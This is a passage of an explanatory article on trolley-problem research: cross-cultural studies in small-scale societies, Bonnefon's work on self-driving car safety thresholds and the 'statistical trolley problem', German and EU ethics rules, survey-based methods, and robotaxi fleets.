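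Their preferred remedy is in dispute. A preregistered comment, *Leakage explains the apparent superiority of Bayesian random effect models*, argued that the recommended models had an unfair advantage in the simulations. Claessens and colleagues defended the models in *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, and added that the usual methods perform badly whether or not theirs are better. The comment did not dispute that researchers need to control for proximity and shared culture, which is the point that matters for the trolley data.

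Some evidence also counts against the broader idea that low relational mobility makes people avoid disreputable opinions. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* (Claessens and Kyritsis, 2022) used large international surveys, one of them with 54,728 people in 32 countries. It found no clear relationship between relational mobility and how justifiable people considered dodging fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes or claiming benefits they were not entitled to. Saying that bribery can be justified presumably makes a bad impression too, so the hypothesis seems to predict that people would condemn it more where friends are hard to replace. But selfish cheating is very different from killing one person to save five, so social pressure might affect what people say about one and not the other.

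The 2022 study by Bago and colleagues looked at individualism and collectivism, which psychologists use more often than relational mobility to compare East and West, and found no strong association with trolley judgments. It did not test relational mobility.

### Villages in Nicaragua, Papua and Colombia

Everyone in the 42-country study had a computer or phone, an internet connection and the ability to read one of ten major languages. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, pointed out that these requirements exclude most people in small-scale societies, where nearly everyone knows everyone else and families live largely on what they grow. Such societies are a good test of a claim about all humans, and they should also be a good test of relational mobility, since people there have few strangers to befriend.

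Few researchers have posed trolley problems to people in such societies. Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) found that people in a Maya community in Mexico, like the website's visitors, objected more to sacrifices that involve physical contact and use the victim as a means. But the Maya participants did not share the common view that causing a death by acting is worse than causing it by failing to act. The website's three problems could not have revealed this difference, because the man in blue has to act to save the five in all of them.

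Winking and Koster worked in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua. Besides the trolley problem, they described a cattle stampede that a man could redirect by closing a gate or stop by pushing someone off a fence. They thought strong pressure to conform and little schooling might make villagers reject sacrificing one person to save others, while close ties and familiarity with death might make them accept it. The villagers accepted such sacrifices more than previously studied populations did, and like the Maya, they did not treat acting as worse than failing to act.

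By contrast, Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person*, reported that the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, were significantly less willing than Westerners to kill one person to save five. Their dilemma involved a falling tree and no pushing, so it was closer to Switch than to Footbridge, yet Winking and Koster describe the rate of sacrifice as lower than in any earlier study. Sorokowski and colleagues, who interviewed the Yali, attributed this reluctance largely to fear that the victim's relatives would take revenge.

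If so, a Yali man who refuses may be counting the likely deaths as carefully as any utilitarian, but expecting more of them. The same doubt applies to the website's figures. Two countries may have the same percentage for Switch for different reasons, which cannot be inferred from a choice between two pictures.

Angarita and Maldonado-Serrano (2025), in *Out-group/in-group personal moral dilemmas in the Kogi worldview*, interviewed 40 Kogi adults in a mountain village in northern Colombia. In their version of Footbridge, a herd of oxen was bearing down on five walkers. They asked whether it was morally permissible to push a seated person into the herd's path, and varied who was Kogi and who was a Westerner.

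| Seated person | Five walkers | Kogi who would permit the push |
|---|---|---|
| Kogi | Western | 35% |
| Western | Kogi | 73% |
| Kogi | Kogi | 75% |
| Western | Western | 65% |

Three of these figures are well above the website's average of 51% for Footbridge, although with a sample of 40 people, each figure is uncertain by about 15 points either way. Angarita and Maldonado-Serrano link the high acceptance to the Kogi belief that they are the elder brothers of humankind, with a duty to protect life. The low figure for sacrificing one Kogi to save five Westerners shows how much the answer can depend on who the people are, which the website's three problems do not specify.

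The Kogi result does not fit the relational mobility hypothesis well. The Kogi know one another by family and clan, and can recognise a stranger's clan from the pattern woven into a bag. Losing friends should be very damaging in a village of 40 houses, yet three quarters of those interviewed would permit pushing one Kogi to save five others. However, nobody has published a relational mobility score for the village. The hypothesis also depends on approval of the push making a bad impression, which it may not do among people who see saving lives as their duty.

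## 2021 to 2026: Bonnefon's book and the shift from crash dilemmas to risk

*The Car That Knew Too Much* has 25 chapters in fewer than 200 pages. Bonnefon tells the story mostly in chronological order, from Dubai in May 2015 through the first experiment and its setbacks to the launch of the Moral Machine. Later chapters cover a row over Mercedes-Benz, Germany's ethics code and a fatal crash involving an Uber test car. The last two chapters are called "We Have to Step Up" and "What Now?"

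Publishers Weekly, an American trade magazine, reviewed the book favourably in September 2021. The reviewer highlighted Bonnefon's suggestion that programmers may have to make cars save fewer lives in a crash in order to save more lives overall. This is the 2016 argument that a mandated setting could lead to more deaths by putting off buyers.

Bonnefon wants society to settle two questions: how many accidents self-driving cars may have, and which accidents they should prevent first.

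### How safe before release?

If the only aim is to save lives, there is a strong case for releasing self-driving cars as soon as they are safer than the average driver. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) cite a 2017 estimate by RAND, an American research organisation, that releasing cars when they are 10% safer would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. The cars would start saving lives sooner, and their driving data would help engineers improve them.

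Safer cars could still kill more people if they lead people to travel more. In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, an article adapted from the book, Bonnefon imagines human drivers who cover a billion miles a year and kill seven people. Self-driving cars would kill five over the same distance. But if everyone switches, enjoys being driven and travels twice as far, the cars kill ten people a year. Bonnefon thinks this may still be preferable. Passengers get something in return for the added risk, but a pedestrian who travels no more than before faces more danger and gains nothing.

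Some people killed by self-driving cars might have survived if they had been driving themselves. Bonnefon sees a consensus forming that the cars are still acceptable once they have fewer accidents per mile than human drivers, and he considers it imperative to use them to save lives.

It is hard to prove that they have reached that point. At the human death rate in Bonnefon's example, a fleet would have to drive about 430 million miles without killing anyone to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that it is safer than human drivers. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. Showing an improvement from seven deaths to five would take several billion miles. Test cars cannot realistically drive that far, so the cars would have to be in wide use before anyone knew whether they met the standard.

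Even with proof that a self-driving car is somewhat safer than average, many people might not want it, because they think they drive much better than average themselves. Shariff and colleagues recruited 3,000 Americans for two nationally representative surveys. In the first, 1,745 people estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and 93% of respondents thought they were at least 10% safer than the average driver. To them, a car that prevents 10% of accidents would seem no better than their own driving. Only 11% of those asked said they would ride in one.

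The 93% figure is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. The scale started at 0, so nobody could say they were worse than average. If a few very bad drivers cause many of the accidents, most people do have fewer than average. The researchers also suspect that many respondents misread the percentage as a ranking, and nine drivers in ten can correctly say they are safer than 10% of drivers. The second survey is more convincing because its 896 respondents ranked themselves directly. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers, when the true median must be 50%.

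In both surveys, people who rated their own driving more highly also demanded safer cars. Shariff and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,925 people on Mechanical Turk to test whether correcting people's self-image would lower their demands. Half of them first read about the tendency to overrate oneself. Those who had read this ranked themselves safer than 61% of drivers on average, compared with 73% for the others. They were also less demanding about the human driver of a hired car, but not detectably less demanding about a self-driving one. Overconfidence may therefore accompany high safety demands without causing much of them.

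Another possible cause is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person. On average, participants in the same experiment wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

Fatal accidents probably increased the public's distrust. In polls by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Shariff and colleagues suggest that the industry should promise less about safety and more about convenience. But in Bonnefon's example, convenience also makes people travel twice as far.

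### From the crash to the cyclist

The Moral Machine is based on the second question, which accidents to prevent first. In *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, Anthony and De Freitas (2019) objected that there is no evidence that human drivers are ever forced to choose instantly between two fatal outcomes. They also argued that a car is unlikely to detect a pedestrian's profession, and that publicity about such dilemmas may increase distrust. Anthony was chief technology officer of Perceptive Automata, a self-driving software company, and De Freitas was a psychologist at Harvard. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), De Freitas and colleagues argued that these dilemmas should not inform engineering or policy.

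The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has given a more physical reason for doubt, which Keeling (2019) summarises in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. Himmelreich argues that a car moving slowly enough for a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in a dilemma, and that one moving too fast to avoid a crash probably lacks the control needed to determine whom it hits.

The Uber death in Arizona was not a trolley problem, because no human or machine weighed one life against another. In *The autonomous car*, a Politique Internationale interview from about 2025, Bonnefon said that the car could not brake by itself and that the operator on board had been watching a television show on her phone.

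Bonnefon concedes that the Moral Machine's scenarios are extremely improbable, but he argues that self-driving cars distribute risk all the time, even when no crash is near. When a car passes a cyclist while a second car is passing it, leaving the cyclist less room makes the cyclist less safe and the people in both cars slightly safer. A human driver could pass cyclists too closely for a lifetime without injuring anyone, but if tens of thousands of cars do the same, the effect will show up in the annual accident figures. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan use the name "statistical trolley problem" for the question of how a car's ordinary driving should spread small risks among passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and others.

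In a hypothetical example, a fleet of self-driving cars overtakes cyclists a billion times a year, and its programmers can choose how much room the cars leave.

| Setting | Cyclists killed | Passengers killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Leave more room | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Leaving cyclists more room saves three cyclists for every passenger it kills, so a utilitarian car would leave more room, while a self-protective car would pass close. The conflict is the same as in the 2016 surveys, but the passenger's extra risk is only one in a billion per pass. Buyers who refuse a car that would deliberately kill them might hardly care about a risk that small.

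Keeling's defence of trolley cases applies here too. The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and pick the action with the highest total. This requires judging how bad each outcome is, as well as how likely. In the table, passing close has the highest total only if a passenger's death counts more than three times as much as a cyclist's. Keeling argues that imaginary cases help to settle such values, much as physicists learn about real gases from the law for an ideal gas, which does not exist.

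In one of Keeling's own cases, a motorcyclist skids towards a crowd. A self-driving car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist, but Keeling thinks it is morally permissible for the car to brake instead and let the crowd die. If so, minimising harm cannot be a car's only goal, however rare such accidents are. An unrealistic case can therefore be useful, but it doesn't follow that the Moral Machine's cases were.

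The European Union's ban on bull bars is a precedent for regulating a transfer of risk. Bull bars are metal tubes on the front of a car that protect it in collisions with large animals. In a city, they protect passengers slightly but make the car more dangerous to pedestrians and cyclists. In 1996, British experts estimated that they caused two or three extra pedestrian deaths a year in the United Kingdom. The ban came later, after a long process of testing and legislation.

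Bonnefon thinks legislators could treat software the same way, but sees two difficulties. A car's programming shifts risk through many small decisions, so its effects are much harder to predict than those of a metal bar. And nobody has defined a just distribution of accidents. Regulators could require self-driving cars to have fewer accidents while keeping today's proportions of victims, but those proportions result from drivers' reflexes and road design, and no one chose them for their fairness.

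Later research made the statistical problem more concrete. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of ordinary traffic and asked how a self-driving car should move. Their preferences differed significantly from a policy of simply avoiding collisions. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* describes a route-planning program that a Munich team tested in simulation. A "selfish" version put cyclists and other vulnerable road users at more risk than the team's ethical version did.

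### Mercedes, Berlin and Brussels

Carmakers learned early that promising to put passengers first can be as damaging as selling a utilitarian car. In 2016 a Mercedes manager said the priority was to protect the people inside the car. Bonnefon recalled in the interview that this caused an outcry, with critics accusing artificial intelligence of putting the comfort of the wealthy first. The outcry came even though many of the 2016 survey participants wanted a car that protected its passengers first for themselves.

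Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules in June 2017. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* that the commission answered Bonnefon's first question by saying authorities should not license automated cars unless they are expected to reduce harm at least somewhat. According to *Ethical guidelines for self-driving automobiles* (2017), the commission also ruled out distinguishing between people by age, gender or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. The rule on age conflicts with one of the Moral Machine's strongest results, the preference for sparing the young.

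Bonnefon later chaired a group of 14 experts for the European Commission. The group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), made 20 recommendations, several of which apply the statistical trolley problem to policy. Under these, every new model or software update must cause no more physical harm than a suitable benchmark based on conventional driving. No category of road user may end up at greater risk than under that benchmark, and benefits such as less pollution cannot make up for extra injuries.

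The group also wants cars to reduce existing inequalities. Researchers would compare each category's share of the harm with its share of time on the road. If cyclists accounted for 2% of the time and 10% of the deaths, for example, regulators could require cars to slow down near them or give them more room. These changes must not raise the harm to any other category above its current level.

That condition makes the policy less utilitarian than it looks. Suppose human drivers making the billion overtakes in the table would kill six cyclists and one passenger. Leaving cyclists more room would save the most lives, but it would double the passenger deaths, so the group's rule would forbid it unless better driving elsewhere offset the increase. The rule also gives today's accident figures some moral weight, even though Bonnefon doubts that they have any moral basis. It uses them only as an upper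 limit for each group, so the distribution of harm between groups can still change.

Bonnefon and colleagues thought it might be impossible to regulate a car's exact behaviour in a crash dilemma, and they wrote no separate rule for one. They suggested that regulators accept whatever behaviour emerges from a fair distribution of risk in ordinary driving. A car may be more cautious near children, for instance, because they move unpredictably. According to Bonnefon, Google's early software already did this. The German ban on distinguishing by age covers unavoidable accidents, so extra caution beforehand need not break it. But a car that always gives children more room might also swerve towards an adult at the last moment, much as it would if it followed a rule that children's lives count for more.

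Regulators have not settled how much risk is acceptable either. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that UN and EU rules require the absence of "unreasonable" risk, while the German regulation is ambiguous and in places seems to assume no risk at all.

### Can surveys settle it?

Bonnefon's move from crashes to everyday risk largely answers the complaint that dilemmas are unrealistic, but it does less to answer the complaint that surveys cannot show what is right. The philosopher Abby Jaques raised two versions of this second objection in *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019), one familiar and one more original. The familiar one is that majority preferences are a poor guide to what should be done, which is why the US Constitution protects minorities.

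Jaques argues that an algorithm is "a policy", not a person. Someone who imagines one crash may want the car to hit an old person instead of a baby. But if every car followed that rule, Jaques argues, old people could no longer safely cross a supermarket car park. Similarly, a rule that cars may hit jaywalkers to spare others would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. Jaques thinks we should ask what kind of world a rule would create. One answer may be to build better crossings and improve visibility so that fewer cars face the choice.

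The car park example is overstated, because old people would be in constant danger only if cars often had to choose between them and babies. But its basic point is sound and fits well with the statistical trolley problem. Bonnefon also asks who will suffer when every car follows the same rule.

Bonnefon ends his article by saying that people must decide together which lives they want to save. He rejects current accident figures as a moral standard because they are a by-product of reflexes and road design. Survey averages have a similar problem, since answers in the studies after 2016 changed depending on whether people imagined themselves or a relative in the car or on the pavement. Asking about small risks instead of certain deaths makes the questions more realistic, but it doesn't make the answers a moral standard.

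Some researchers are nevertheless trying to program cars from survey answers. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, had 89 Dutch university students make 24 choices between possible actions by a car. The actions differed in six respects, including physical harm, legality and who was responsible for the danger. The researchers calculated how much weight the students gave to each, and a formula using those weights predicted about 64% of their choices. They present the method as a proof of concept and suggest updating the weights as society's values change. The method can describe people's preferences but cannot show whether those preferences are unjust.

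Surveys are more defensible when combined with expert judgment, which *Goodness behind a wheel* describes as a "hybrid" method. Ethicists and lawmakers could exclude some rules, as the German commission did with those based on age, and surveys could then show which of the remaining rules the public would accept. This fits Bonnefon's stated aim of informing authorities, but it means that surveys alone cannot justify any rule.

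### When a fleet operator chooses the car

The 2016 surveys asked people to imagine buying a self-driving car, but by 2026 passengers in several American cities could hire a robotaxi. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), data published by Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, suggest that its cars have far fewer injury and property-damage crashes than benchmarks for human drivers. Deployed self-driving systems still fail mainly by misperceiving or misclassifying objects, which again suggests that a car is more likely to fail to recognize a pedestrian than to choose which pedestrian to hit.

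Waymo's figures are encouraging evidence on Bonnefon's first question, though they come from the company itself. The EU group's warnings about comparisons with human drivers apply to them. Robotaxis may drive in better weather or on easier roads than the human drivers in the benchmark, and they should be compared with equally modern cars. Human drivers also fail to report many crashes, which makes them look safer than they are and could hide some of the robotaxis' advantage. Injuries and damage are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can show an improvement in them long before it has driven the hundreds of millions of miles needed for firm conclusions about deaths. Miles driven before a major software update also may not reflect the safety of the current version.

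The operator of a robotaxi chooses its crash rule. If a single operator served everyone in the invented town of riders and walkers, it would give all its cars the same program. Nobody could then gain by choosing a different car, and residents who understood this would want the safer, utilitarian fleet.

Competition could bring the social dilemma back. If two companies served the town, one could attract passengers, who pay the fares, by promising to protect them ahead of pedestrians and cyclists, and the other might have to follow. But an operator may have to compensate victims outside its cars as well as inside them, and a city can revoke its permission to use the streets. This gives the operator reasons to protect everyone that a private buyer may not have.

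The statistical trolley problem is also much easier to regulate in a fleet than among privately owned cars from many manufacturers, each with its own settings. Thousands of cars with the same software produce a common record, so an authority could check whether cyclists were suffering more than their share of the harm and require a change.

Passengers may still have doubts about self-driving cars when they hire one instead of owning it. When Shariff and colleagues asked about hired rides, people still demanded more safety from a self-driving car than from a human driver. Robotaxi passengers don't have to buy the car, though, which matters because people might balk at paying an extra €20,000 for a self-driving one, as Bonnefon said in the interview. He considered the time passengers save a strong argument for self-driving cars.

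In the same interview, Bonnefon was cautious about how soon self-driving cars would spread, and expected it to take at least another ten years to settle the legal rules definitively. He also said the industry cannot build its future by spending years on the rarest accident scenarios. He was more concerned that regulators still had no indisputable statistical way to verify that a large fleet is safe.
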